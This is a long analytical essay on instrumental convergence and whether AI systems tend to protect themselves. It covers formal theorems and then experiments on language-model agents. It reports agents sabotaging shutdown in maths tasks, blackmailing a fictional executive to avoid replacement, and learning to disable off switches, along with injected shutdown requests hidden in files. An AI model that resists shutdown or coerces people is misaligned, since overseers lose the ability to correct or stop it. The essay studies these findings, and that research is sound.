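Insects support Omohundro in one respect, because their self-protection arises as a means to something else. If natural selection in effect favours only leaving descendants, then survival has no value by itself, just as staying switched on has none for the chess robot. Insects tend to protect themselves because dead ones leave no more offspring, and the bee stops protecting itself when its death does more for its relatives. But natural selection shaped every insect species by the same standard, so a million species are all variations on one example. They are little evidence of whether a wide range of different goals would lead to self-protection.

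Even an agent that deliberates may not share its shaper's goal. Natural selection favoured human traits that tended to produce descendants, yet many people plan carefully to have no children. A shaper can build in a fear of fast-moving objects instead of a wish to survive, and an agent with that fear would plan how to escape them without caring about death as such. The two goals are most likely to coincide in a self-improving system, where, as Omohundro points out, the shaper is part of the system it shapes. Such a system uses its own utility function to guide its redesign.

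### Squirrels and roads

In the volume by Eden and colleagues, Allen and Wallach use a squirrel to challenge the sequence of architectures. Calling the squirrel a learning system would leave most of the difference between it and the roundworm *C. elegans* unexplained, because the roundworm also learns, with 302 neurons. They remark that squirrels may be rational utility maximisers in some environments, but not on roads, and that rational shapers have blind spots. They also say there is no way to test whether natural selection has made today's squirrels more rational than their ancestors.

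Their complaint that the thesis rules nothing out is about heuristics, or simple rules of thumb. They suggest that these may make organisms smart in ways that more cumbersome optimising procedures cannot easily exploit in typical environments. If this is all Omohundro means by "as rational as possible", they write, his thesis has "no teeth".

The squirrel's failure on roads does not contradict the model. A squirrel that darts back and forth in front of a car may be using a tactic that works against hawks. The shaper's probabilities gave no weight to the danger from cars, just as they gave none to the rustling grass in the shadow reflex example. But this defence is too easy, because if Omohundro can use *P* to explain any failure, choose *U* to fit any success and use *C* to explain any clumsiness, then every animal will turn out to be as rational as possible.

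Omohundro's text contains a better answer. "As rational as possible" means that no other design in the class has a higher expected utility, which is much stricter than being useful. An animal that always flees never gets caught, but it doesn't meet this standard in the model because it loses 1 unit of utility per moment instead of 0.2. Omohundro also has a reason to expect the same protective behaviour from systems with very different purposes, which a catalogue of heuristics would not predict. Almost any goal requires space, time, matter and energy, so almost any shaper will favour systems that don't lose them.

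To test the answer, researchers must fix *U*, *P* and *C* before looking at the behaviour. Lewis and colleagues make this a rule of their method. The environment to which a system has adapted may differ from the one in which it is observed, as the squirrel's does, so researchers must specify both. They must then derive the best program without using the behaviour they want to explain.

One of their examples is an experiment in which people respond to a tone by voice and to a picture by hand. The experimenters pay for speed and deduct money for responses in the wrong order, and this payment scheme supplies *U*. Thousands of practice trials supply the environment. The class *C* differs between two rival theories of the mind, because people can select only one response at a time under one theory and several at once under the other. Each theory therefore has its own best program, whose reaction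 times the researchers can compare with people's.

The shadow example could fail a test of the same kind. If capture counts as a loss of 10 and fleeing as a loss of 1, an animal should flee only if more than 10 per cent of shadows mean predators. A biologist could measure the risk on an island with few predators and see whether the animals there have lost the reflex. So Allen and Wallach are wrong that the model must fit any behaviour, but right about how Omohundro used it, because he did not specify *U*, *P* and *C* for any real insect. Even a successful test would confirm only what the animals do, not that they have a goal.

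### Would a reflex improve itself?

In his 2013 post, Omohundro adds that weak systems may at first be unable to act fully on their motivations, but that they will be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they can. If this is true, the limits of simple systems are much less reassuring.

This is plausible for a system that deliberates. A weak chess robot that can predict that more memory would improve its results has a reason to get more. It may then be able to plan precautions that it couldn't plan before.

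The claim fails for the shadow reflex. Neither of its two entries changes the table, and *T* and *A* would not use extra memory. The reflex also doesn't have a motivation that it is too weak to act on. A simple system can gather resources if its shaper gave it a rule for doing so, as a caterpillar does when it eats and grows, but this doesn't make it try to reason better.

Natural selection might improve the reflex over many generations, but Omohundro's own account of diminishing returns implies that the improvement will often stop. If a better eye saves 0.14 but uses 0.2, selection will leave the animal as it is. His explanation of why insects persist therefore counts against a general tendency for weak systems to become stronger.

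A learner that does not deliberate is harder to judge. Suppose a model-free robot has an upgrade among its possible actions. The upgrade costs 2 units of reward immediately and brings 1 extra unit at every later step. If the robot discounts each step by γ, the extra reward is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 this comes to 9, so a robot that tries the upgrade at random often enough should learn to choose it. With γ at 0.5 it comes to 1, so the robot should learn to avoid the upgrade. Omohundro's claim can be true of a system that never deliberates, much as the small gridworld network learned to disable its off switch. But someone has to make the upgrade available, the robot has to try it by chance, and γ has to be high enough for the robot to learn to choose it.

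### What a good heuristic implies about goals

Omohundro's model is one of several attempts to define rationality for agents with limited resources. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that the definition of rational behaviour should take account of the characteristics of the organism making the choice. In 1956 he asked how simple the mechanisms of choice could be and still produce the main features of adaptive behaviour.

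His best-known answer was satisficing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains as considering options until one meets an aspiration level, the least the chooser will accept. Lieder and Griffiths's *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) gives the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five.

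Satisficing of this kind requires something like a goal in the agent. The person must keep track of the $5 and compare each gamble with it, and would choose differently if the target rose to $10. But an aspiration level need not concern survival, even if it helps an animal to survive. An animal can eat until its stomach is full without representing starvation. The shadow reflex lacks even an aspiration level, since it compares nothing with a standard.

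Economists often follow Milton Friedman in treating people *as if* they maximised utility, while ignoring what causes their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists who describe people this way concede that people are not really maximising. Simon wanted to know which procedures people use. Omohundro's pre-programmed insect maximises utility only in Friedman's sense, and the procedure it uses is to look up its actions in a table.

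Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), offer a definition much like Omohundro's. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better on average in the environments in question. The number of possible programs for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory is 2 to the power of 2²⁶, which has about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs must have the best expected results in tournament chess on that machine, although nobody knows which.

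Unlike Omohundro, Russell and Subramanian say outright where the utility function belongs. They place it outside the agent, as a statement of the designer's problem. An agent may represent the function but doesn't have to. They are initially concerned with what an agent does, not with "whether it thinks at all".

Their main example is a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters into bins. It jams if a new letter arrives before it has sorted or rejected the previous one. Suppose it has three ways to read an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 for quality. If a new letter arrives every 6 seconds, the best program uses only the 5-second method, because the 7-second method reads better but would jam the machine. With this program, the machine behaves in a way that keeps it running, but the goal of getting letters to the right place belongs to the postal service.

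Resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths developed to explain human thinking, at first seems to put the goal back into the agent. It rates a heuristic by

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

and the utility in the general theory is the agent's own. But Lieder and Griffiths do not think that people usually carry out this calculation. They suggest that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most such problems, and that the solution may be a simple rule. Someone can therefore use an excellent heuristic without knowing what makes it excellent, or even what it is for. Lieder and Griffiths present the theory as a method for building models of the mind, and they say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

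The goal is an assumption in such a model. Lewis and colleagues let the utility function represent the task an experimenter sets, what a person finds rewarding, or an organism's biological fitness, and the equation is the same in each case. They also treat the search for the best program as the theorist's tool, which stands in for whatever process of evolution, learning or planning produced the behaviour. A close match between the model and the behaviour is good evidence that some such process fitted the behaviour to that utility, but it does not settle whether the agent now pursues that utility.

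An experimenter could find out by suddenly changing the utility, as psychologists do when they spoil a rat's food. In the task with the tone and the picture, the experimenters could announce that they will now pay for responses in the opposite order. Participants working for the money should try to switch on the next trial, while those acting from habit would keep to the old order.

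## What instrumental convergence requires of an agent

Omohundro's claim about self-protection is one case of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012. The thesis is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

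The fact that something would help an agent achieve its goals does not by itself show that the agent is likely to pursue it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lays out the argument for self-preservation that surviving would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue survival and therefore to avoid shutdown. The argument applies to an agent only if it meets at least three conditions: its survival must affect how well it achieves its goal, it must be able to affect its survival, and its policy must be sensitive to the connection.

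### Whether deliberation is necessary

A system can have something at stake in its survival without deliberating. The small gridworld network that learned to disable its off switch earned points for reaching a square and lost them when an interruption stopped it. This was true whether or not the network represented the points or the interruption. The goal may belong to whatever shaped the system rather than to the system itself, as it probably does with a reflex, but being off still makes the outcome worse by the standard that shaped it.

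A system's ability to influence its survival also doesn't depend on deliberation. A thermostat can't influence its survival because it can only switch the heating on or off. A button that disables an off switch works equally well whether the system planned to press it or rolled over it by chance. Someone has to put such means within the system's reach, but they needn't have self-protection in mind. An engineer who builds a cleaning robot that can close doors may never have considered that it could shut people out of the room where it charges.

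Deliberation matters most for the sensitivity of the policy. The chess robot's model includes the plug, so the robot can work out that guarding the plug keeps it from losing games. Training or natural selection can replace this calculation, as training did for the gridworld network. But they respond to the connection between self-protection and the agent's goal only while they are operating. Training can also miss the connection, as it did for Rainbow, whose learning rule ignored the interruptions.

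An agent can therefore meet all three conditions without deliberating, provided that something else has already compared the results of different policies.

### A universe of regions and resources

The first attempt to prove part of Omohundro's thesis was about resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe a universe made up of separate regions. Each region has a state, which changes according to what the agent does there. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions:

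*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent always carries out a plan that maximizes this sum. Benson-Tilsen and Soares then ask whether the agent will leave a region alone if it doesn't care what happens there.

Suppose that a chess robot gets its electricity from a generator in another room, and places no value on the state of that room. It can win 1,000 games with the generator and none without it, and running the generator uses up nothing that the robot needs elsewhere. Then every optimal plan includes running the generator. This remains true if the robot cares a little about the room. If the best and worst states of the room differ by at most Δ in the robot's utility, the robot will still use it whenever

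best result with the room's resources > best result without them + Δ

where both results leave out the value of the room itself. A robot that would give up five wins to keep the room undisturbed will run the generator anyway. If it would give up 1,001 wins, the theorem no longer settles what it will do.

A toy example in the same work shows how this can harm anyone who lives in such a region. Each region is a row of cells that contain 0 or 1. The agent can destroy a cell to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit to flip another cell. People live in a region that reads 0101 and like it that way, while the agent wants as many 1s as possible in a second region, which reads 0000. Using only the second region, the agent could destroy two cells and flip the other two, but if it destroys all four of the people's cells, it can flip all four in the second region. If it also wanted 1s in the people's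 region, it would still change 0101, destroying or flipping the 0s there until at most one remained.

Self-preservation is hard to represent in this model, because the agent is not in any of the regions and nothing can damage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a modeller could remove all the agent's effective actions when some region enters a particular state, but they describe such solutions as somewhat ad hoc. They also assume that the agent finds the best plan. They expect a powerful system that only approximates this ideal to strip a region of resources if it can work out how, but acknowledge that the model can't show when a given bounded agent would start to do so. The model therefore doesn't directly support Omohundro's claim that the drives extend to systems of bounded rationality.

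### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use a standard reinforcement learning model with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. Shutdown is one of these states, and the agent cannot leave it. They consider every way of assigning rewards to the states, rather than one particular agent's rewards, and ask how many of these assignments make it best to avoid shutdown.

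Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, or stay on and settle permanently in a library, a workshop or a garden. It cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, to these four outcomes. In six of them, being off gets the highest reward, so the robot should let someone switch it off. In the other 18, one of the three places gets the highest reward, and the robot has to stay on to reach it. So the robot does better by staying on under 75 per cent of these goals, although none of them includes survival as an aim. If staying on could lead to *n* different final outcomes, the share would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

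The theorem in the 2019 work is weaker than this example suggests. It shows that "most" goals favour avoiding shutdown only in the sense that at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour it as oppose it. The result also concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so a reward collected on the way doesn't count.

Turner and colleagues connect this result with power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state's power is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state gets 0.5 on average, while an agent that can choose between two states gets 0.67, because it takes the better one. Moving to the state with more power is usually best for most goals, but in one small environment it is best for only a third of random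 goals.

The proof doesn't require the agent to deliberate. An optimal policy is in effect a table that lists what to do in each state, and it doesn't matter whether the agent worked it out or an engineer wrote it. The proof therefore covers some stimulus-response systems, as long as their senses can tell the states apart. But it covers only policies that are optimal for some reward, and very few real policies are.

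### Systems that someone could aim at another goal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the policies don't have to be optimal. They treat a way of making decisions as a function that takes some setting, such as a list of rewards, and gives the probability of each outcome. The function is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting is enough to switch its choice from the first set to the second.

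Their introductory example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. If a list of values for these outcomes makes death the best, swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. If the player's choice changes to match these swaps, at least twice as many lists lead to survival as to death. For the robot with three places to go, the same argument gives at least three times as many, which explains the 75 per cent figure when the robot does not optimise perfectly.

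The decisions need not be intelligent. A player that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time whatever the values are. A learning algorithm also qualifies if it explores well enough. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so rearranging the rewards cannot make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms stays in the first room for the key if keys are worth more than swords, and leaves to get a sword if swords are worth more.

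Whether a system tends to protect itself depends heavily on what it assigns values to. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless its first move is to climb down a ladder. A system that assigns values to the moves themselves will prefer one of the other four under 80 per cent of the possible lists, and will die as a result. A system that assigns values to final outcomes will usually climb down, because it can reach more outcomes alive than dead. Retargetability by itself can therefore make self-protection less likely, and it favours survival only in systems whose choices depend on where their actions lead.

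Turner and Tadepalli also describe a system that isn't retargetable because it makes the same choice every time. The shadow reflex is similar, because neither of its entries takes a value as input. But whoever shaped the reflex may be retargetable. If an engineer chose the reflex that led the robot to whichever of the four outcomes had the highest reward, 18 of the 24 lists would produce a reflex that kept the robot away from its off switch. The finished reflex would not contain the list used to choose it. Turner and Tadepalli likewise write that retargetability is a property of the training process and power-seeking is a property of the trained policy.

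This makes part of Omohundro's claim about insects defensible. Shapers with many different goals would mostly produce systems that keep themselves going, even if the systems never deliberate. We can't tell from insects how often this happens, since nearly all of them had the same shaper. People have bred a few species for a different goal. The domestic silk moth, bred for silk for thousands of years, can't fly and depends on people to survive.

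### How much the count predicts

The 75 per cent is the share of possible goals that favour resisting, not the chance that the next robot will resist being switched off. Thorstad objects to treating the two as the same because an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he could list many other crimes he might commit against her instead. Most rearrangements of his values over these options would favour a crime, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't give him values at random. Similarly, if engineers used only the six lists of rewards on which being off is best, none of their robots would resist, even though 75 per cent of the possible goals would still favour resisting.

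Turner and colleagues had already partly allowed for this objection. They note that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good one, and they deny having proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. The objection still matters because people often cite the theorem as though it predicted what trained systems will do. Such a prediction needs evidence about which goals a training procedure actually produces.

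The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine final states and staying in the world has three, nine of the twelve outcomes are in Dreamland, so the argument that gave 75 per cent for staying on now gives 75 per cent for entering Dreamland. It would be absurd to try to make AI safe by adding such states. A defender of the theorem can reply that any sophisticated agent would regard the nine states as much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic, but points out that accepting this reply means giving up on counting states. Outcomes should presumably count separately only if the agents are likely to care about the difference, and a modeller can't judge that without knowing something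 about their goals.

Thorstad objects that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, not about taking control of humanity. This is a serious gap in an argument for catastrophe, but it matters much less here because avoiding shutdown is the behaviour relevant to self-protection.

In his work on the shutdown problem, Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals. Survival can serve one of these goals without serving them overall. Suppose the chess robot, which faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 wins, also cares about doing what the roboticist asks, and values this as much as 200 wins. Guarding the plug would save 100 wins on average but lose the equivalent of 205, so the robot leaves the plug alone even though it still has an instrumental reason to survive.

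He also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that concerns particular agents rather than most goals. An agent can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, works backwards from the predicted results of each action, and doesn't care about interfering with the button as such. The agent will then reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers the outcome of doing so. This prediction is much firmer than a count of goals, but it requires deliberation, which the other theorems don't. It also fails for an agent that minds interfering. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what he finds on a walk, but drops it when asked.

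### Survival without control

Gallow also considers agents with randomly selected desires, but he reaches a weaker conclusion than Turner and colleagues. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he argues that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He does not include survival among these biases, and Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that Gallow thinks we should give no better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival.

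The example with four outcomes suggests how even odds and 75 per cent can both be right. The robot that stays on can choose between the library, the workshop and the garden. If someone else instead picked one of the three at random, staying on would be worth the average of their rewards. That average is lower than the reward for being off when being off has a reward of 10 or 5, so the robot should then let someone switch it off. The average is higher when being off has a reward of 2 or 0, so the robot should then stay on. Staying on is therefore better in 12 of the 24 lists, or 50 per cent. The original example favours survival because the robot controls which outcome it gets if it stays on.

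Gallow's own result can therefore support some bias towards survival, because a working machine normally has more choices ahead of it than one that is off. The size of the bias depends on how much the machine can do while it is on. It should be large for a robot that can go anywhere and small for one that will stay in a cupboard whether it is on or off.

Tarsney defends the link between survival and power on similar grounds. An agent that survives could do nothing, which would often lead to the same results as its destruction. Survival then adds options without removing any, so an expected-utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose survival than destruction. This involves some idealisation, because doing nothing is not the same as being off if, for example, the machine is using electricity that a hospital needs.

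The argument also predicts less once survival has a price, because the agent then gains some options and loses others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can say which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of influence over a set of possible outcomes. With four outcomes, one kind lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the rest with a sixth each. Which is better depends on what sort of goal the agent has:

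| Goal | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, and one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome, so neither kind of influence is more useful for goals in general. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may have limited predictive value, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for nearly every goal, so such agents might accept large losses or risks to gain it.

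The thesis therefore predicts self-protection most reliably when an agent can protect itself with little effort or disruption to its work. A mobile robot that can avoid a fall by turning slightly will do so for almost any goal that requires it to keep working. If the robot could survive only by abandoning its work for a year, an observer would need to know its goal to predict what it would do.

Clark thinks that for most settled goals, people's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage. The argument does not depend on how goals are distributed, because an agent is less likely to achieve a goal that takes time if someone may stop it first. Yet Clark concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The chess robot's rule is to guard the plug whenever *pV* > *c*. The argument shows that *V* is above zero for many goals, but it gives no values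 for *V*, the chance *p* of being unplugged, or the cost *c* of preventing it.

### Goals inside and outside the search space

Jan Broersen, writing for Responsible Intelligent Systems, rejects the instrumental convergence thesis because he denies that programs have goals at all. He is willing to talk as if they did, because designers find it useful. But he argues that even then, designers define a program's goal relative to a search space, and that the goal has no meaning outside that space.

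He is right about ordinary chess programs. Being switched off makes no difference to anything such a program evaluates, and none of its moves could prevent a shutdown. The program therefore fails two of the conditions for instrumental self-preservation, and it will still fail them if it gets better at chess.

But the argument doesn't show that search spaces have to be small. The gridworld network's rewards were defined over a grid that included a button for disabling its off switch, and this was enough for the network to learn to use the button. Leike and colleagues put the button there deliberately. An engineer who trains a robot in a real building may not know everything the robot could do there, so the search space can include ways for the robot to protect itself that nobody chose to include.

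Broersen writes that if someone taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it killed its opponent. He is right that the danger would come from the drone's other abilities and not from chess. But his example also implies that a harmless goal can lead to harm in a system with a wide enough range of actions, which is most of what Omohundro wanted to show. The remaining disagreement is over which systems have such a range, and the answer will vary by system.

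### Whether machines inherit a survival instinct

LeCun and Zador argue that AI never evolved and so never acquired a survival instinct. Such an instinct is another possible source of self-protection, and it would work even when survival served no further purpose, as the fear of death does in people. The instrumental argument doesn't depend on a machine having one, and evidence that a machine had acquired one wouldn't show that it had reasoned from its goals.

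Hendrycks expects AI systems to acquire such instincts because he thinks the race between developers already exposes these systems to natural selection, without anyone intending it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich replied that the process looks much more like the domestication of animals. Boudry writes in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* that human designers decide which systems get to "reproduce", and that they select for cooperativeness, friendliness and obedience. He would expect selfish instincts only if people let AI systems evolve through blind natural selection.

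Domestication is the better comparison as long as developers decide which models to keep. It is less reassuring than Boudry suggests, because developers may select for self-protection without noticing. Suppose a developer tests a hundred agents, keeps the ten that finish the most tasks, and sometimes has to interrupt an agent halfway through. Agents that avoid interruptions will finish more tasks, so they are more likely to be kept unless the developer penalises the avoidance. Even though the developer fully controls the selection and wants only useful agents, the resulting population would tend to resist interruption, for the same reason that the gridworld network learned to press its button.

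LeCun and Zador also overlook that a machine can pick up evolved tendencies from people. Language models learn from human text, and people write a great deal about staying alive. *Existential Indifference* (2026) suggests that when such models protect themselves in experiments, they are most likely reproducing a pattern from this text rather than deriving a drive from first principles. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that self-preservation could arise as a means to some other goal or through the imitation of people, and adds that some operators might deliberately build self-preserving systems.

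These origins lead to different predictions. If a machine protects itself as a means to finishing a task, it should stop protecting itself when survival no longer helps with the task. If it is imitating people, its behaviour should depend more on whether the situation resembles those in which people fight for their lives. If the tendency came from selection for finishing tasks, it might persist even when survival does not help with the task and people in a similar situation would not fight for their lives.

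### The thesis without the word "drive"

The theorems can be stated without the word "drive". They support roughly the claim that if a process chooses a system's policy by how well it serves a goal, and if staying on keeps more of the possible outcomes available and has little downside, then for most goals the process will choose a policy that keeps the system on. The process can be the system's own deliberation, a training procedure or an engineer filling in a table of actions.

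Put this way, the thesis no longer suggests an inner push. It gives no reason to expect that a machine will keep protecting itself when survival has stopped being useful, or that the risk of being unplugged will make it more careful about heat. The insect also does not count as an example of an agent with an instrumental goal under this version, though it is still an example of what a shaper can produce.

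Stated as "most goals would be easier to achieve by staying on," the thesis also no longer reads as a prediction about every machine. It does not specify which goal a particular robot has, whether the robot can do anything about being switched off, or whether its training or reasoning has led it to connect staying on with achieving its goal.

The remaining account is useful to engineers because they can change each of these conditions. They can give the robot a goal that ends at six o'clock, keep the off switch out of its reach, or use a learning rule that ignores interruptions. They also have a reason to check a robot that nobody would describe as wanting to live. A robot rewarded only for clean floors may learn to stay away from the person with the remote control if being switched off during training reduces that reward.

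## Self-protective behaviour in language-model agents

Most systems that people now describe as having a survival drive are language-model agents. In these agents, a program sends a language model text about the task and surroundings, carries out any action specified in the model's answer, and sends back the result. The agent can therefore run commands and send emails as well as produce text.

### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

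In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that requesting another problem would shut it down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* gives a rate of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions. The two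 reports of Grok 4's rate may refer to different versions of the prompt, since Palisade found that the instruction's position also affected the results.

Palisade then tried a physical robot, which also sometimes resisted. An instruction to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not end it.

### Four explanations

The agent may be keeping itself running as a means to solving the problems, as the chess robot guards its plug.

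Training may instead have given the agent a habit of finishing tasks. Palisade's researchers suggested that developers who reward models mainly for correct answers in maths and coding may unintentionally teach them to work around obstacles, including instructions. Such an agent would be expected to keep working on a task that has lost its value, as a rat does when it acts from habit.

Third, the agent may be imitating people or playing a part. A prompt about an AI that faces deletion may lead the model to play a character who fights to survive. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds analysed language models in terms of role-play in 2023. If their account applies to these cases, resistance should depend heavily on how the prompt describes the situation, and it could occur even when the agent has no task.

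An agent that resists shutdown may also have misread its instructions. If a user tells it to solve ten problems and to allow a shutdown after the third, the two instructions conflict, and the agent has no rule for choosing between them. If this is why it resists, a clear rule should end the resistance, and a threat of deletion shouldn't bring it back.

| Explanation | Task already finished | Task no longer matters | Shutdown clearly has priority | Deletion instead of a pause |
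|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goal | Resistance ends, unless more tasks will follow | Resistance ends | Resistance ends if obedience now outweighs the task | More resistance if a pause would let the agent finish later |
| Habit of finishing tasks | Resistance ends | Resistance continues | Depends on what else training taught | Little change |
| Imitation or role-play | Resistance may continue | Resistance may continue | Depends on the character | More resistance |
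| Misread instruction | Resistance ends | Resistance ends once the agent knows | Resistance ends | No change |

These explanations can be true together. An agent might misread an order because training has made it so intent on finishing tasks.

### Clarifying the order

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the last explanation in a similar environment. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that allowing the shutdown came before everything else, and told them exactly how to comply. All three models then complied every time, in 1,000 runs for Gemini and 500 for each of the others. They still did so when also told that a newer model would replace them and that they would be wiped. In another test, the researchers kept the original wording but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, and again saw compliance in every run. They concluded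 that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a general wish to survive. They thought it came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. They added that clarifying their own instructions had not eliminated resistance in every model. The two groups largely agree that the models were trying to finish the maths, and disagree mainly about how far clear instructions solve the problem.

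Giving the shutdown instruction priority does not show whether a model resisted because of a misunderstanding or an instrumental goal. The chess robot that valued obedience as much as 200 wins left its plug alone without misunderstanding anything. A language model might likewise see that a shutdown will stop its maths, and resist unless it values obeying the order more than continuing the maths. Moving the shutdown to the end is more informative, because a model that strongly valued running for its own sake should have resisted then too, unless it valued obedience more. Palisade did find that models that already resisted did so modestly more when told they would never run again. We would not expect this if they had only misread the instruction, because the news does not change which instruction has priority.

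An agent may also fail to stop because it cannot confirm that the order is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took records of agents and developers working on software, inserted a shutdown request, and asked a model to continue from there. In some runs, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 per cent of runs on one set of tasks without this option, and always stopped with it. The option reduced Kimi K3's failure rate from 29.1 to 3.9 per cent.

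Some of that caution was sensible. When the researchers hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 in only one. A model that treats every unverified message as suspect will look trustworthy in this test but resistant to shutdown in the other.

Doubt about whether a request to stop is genuine cannot explain every failure to stop. In the developers' sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the request and confirmed it. A few of these may have been mistakes, since in 18.5 per cent of all failures in those sessions the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

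### Replacement by a system with the same goal

Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in fictional companies. According to Anthropic's highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the models were given only harmless business goals. Some faced replacement by an updated version, and others had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. In the best-known scenario, the agent read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent.

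In one control, the researchers gave the agent no explicit goal and told it that its replacement would have the same priorities, and most models still resorted to blackmail. This is hard to explain as a wish to finish the work, since an agent with that wish, like the chess robot, should let an equally good copy take over. Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about the replacement, or that their own shutdown would be bad for the company, so they may not have accepted the experiment's premise. Others wrote that self-preservation was essential and gave no further reason.

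LawAI argues in a commentary that the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates for goal-seeking systems best explain the behaviour, without any need to credit the models with "true" intentions. This explanation works well when replacement would defeat the agent's goal. It explains much less when the replacement would pursue the same goal, unless the agent also aims to pursue that goal itself.

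*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the separate problem that the scenario left harmful action as the only way to protect the goal, so an agent might have treated the emails as a puzzle with one solution. The review concludes that such experiments cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenario triggers.

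Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test. If the model had simply been acting out a story, it should not have blackmailed less often when it recognised the story as fiction. But training may have taught it to behave well in anything that looks like a safety test. The comparison also groups runs by what the model wrote, so whatever led it to write that the situation was real could also have made blackmail more likely.

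Anthropic later trained Claude on AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the most recent Claude models are at or near zero. The reduction fits the imitation explanation, because the stories gave the model better characters to imitate. The evidence would be stronger if the stories had been used without the principles, which may also have lowered the rate.

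### Agents that have to find energy

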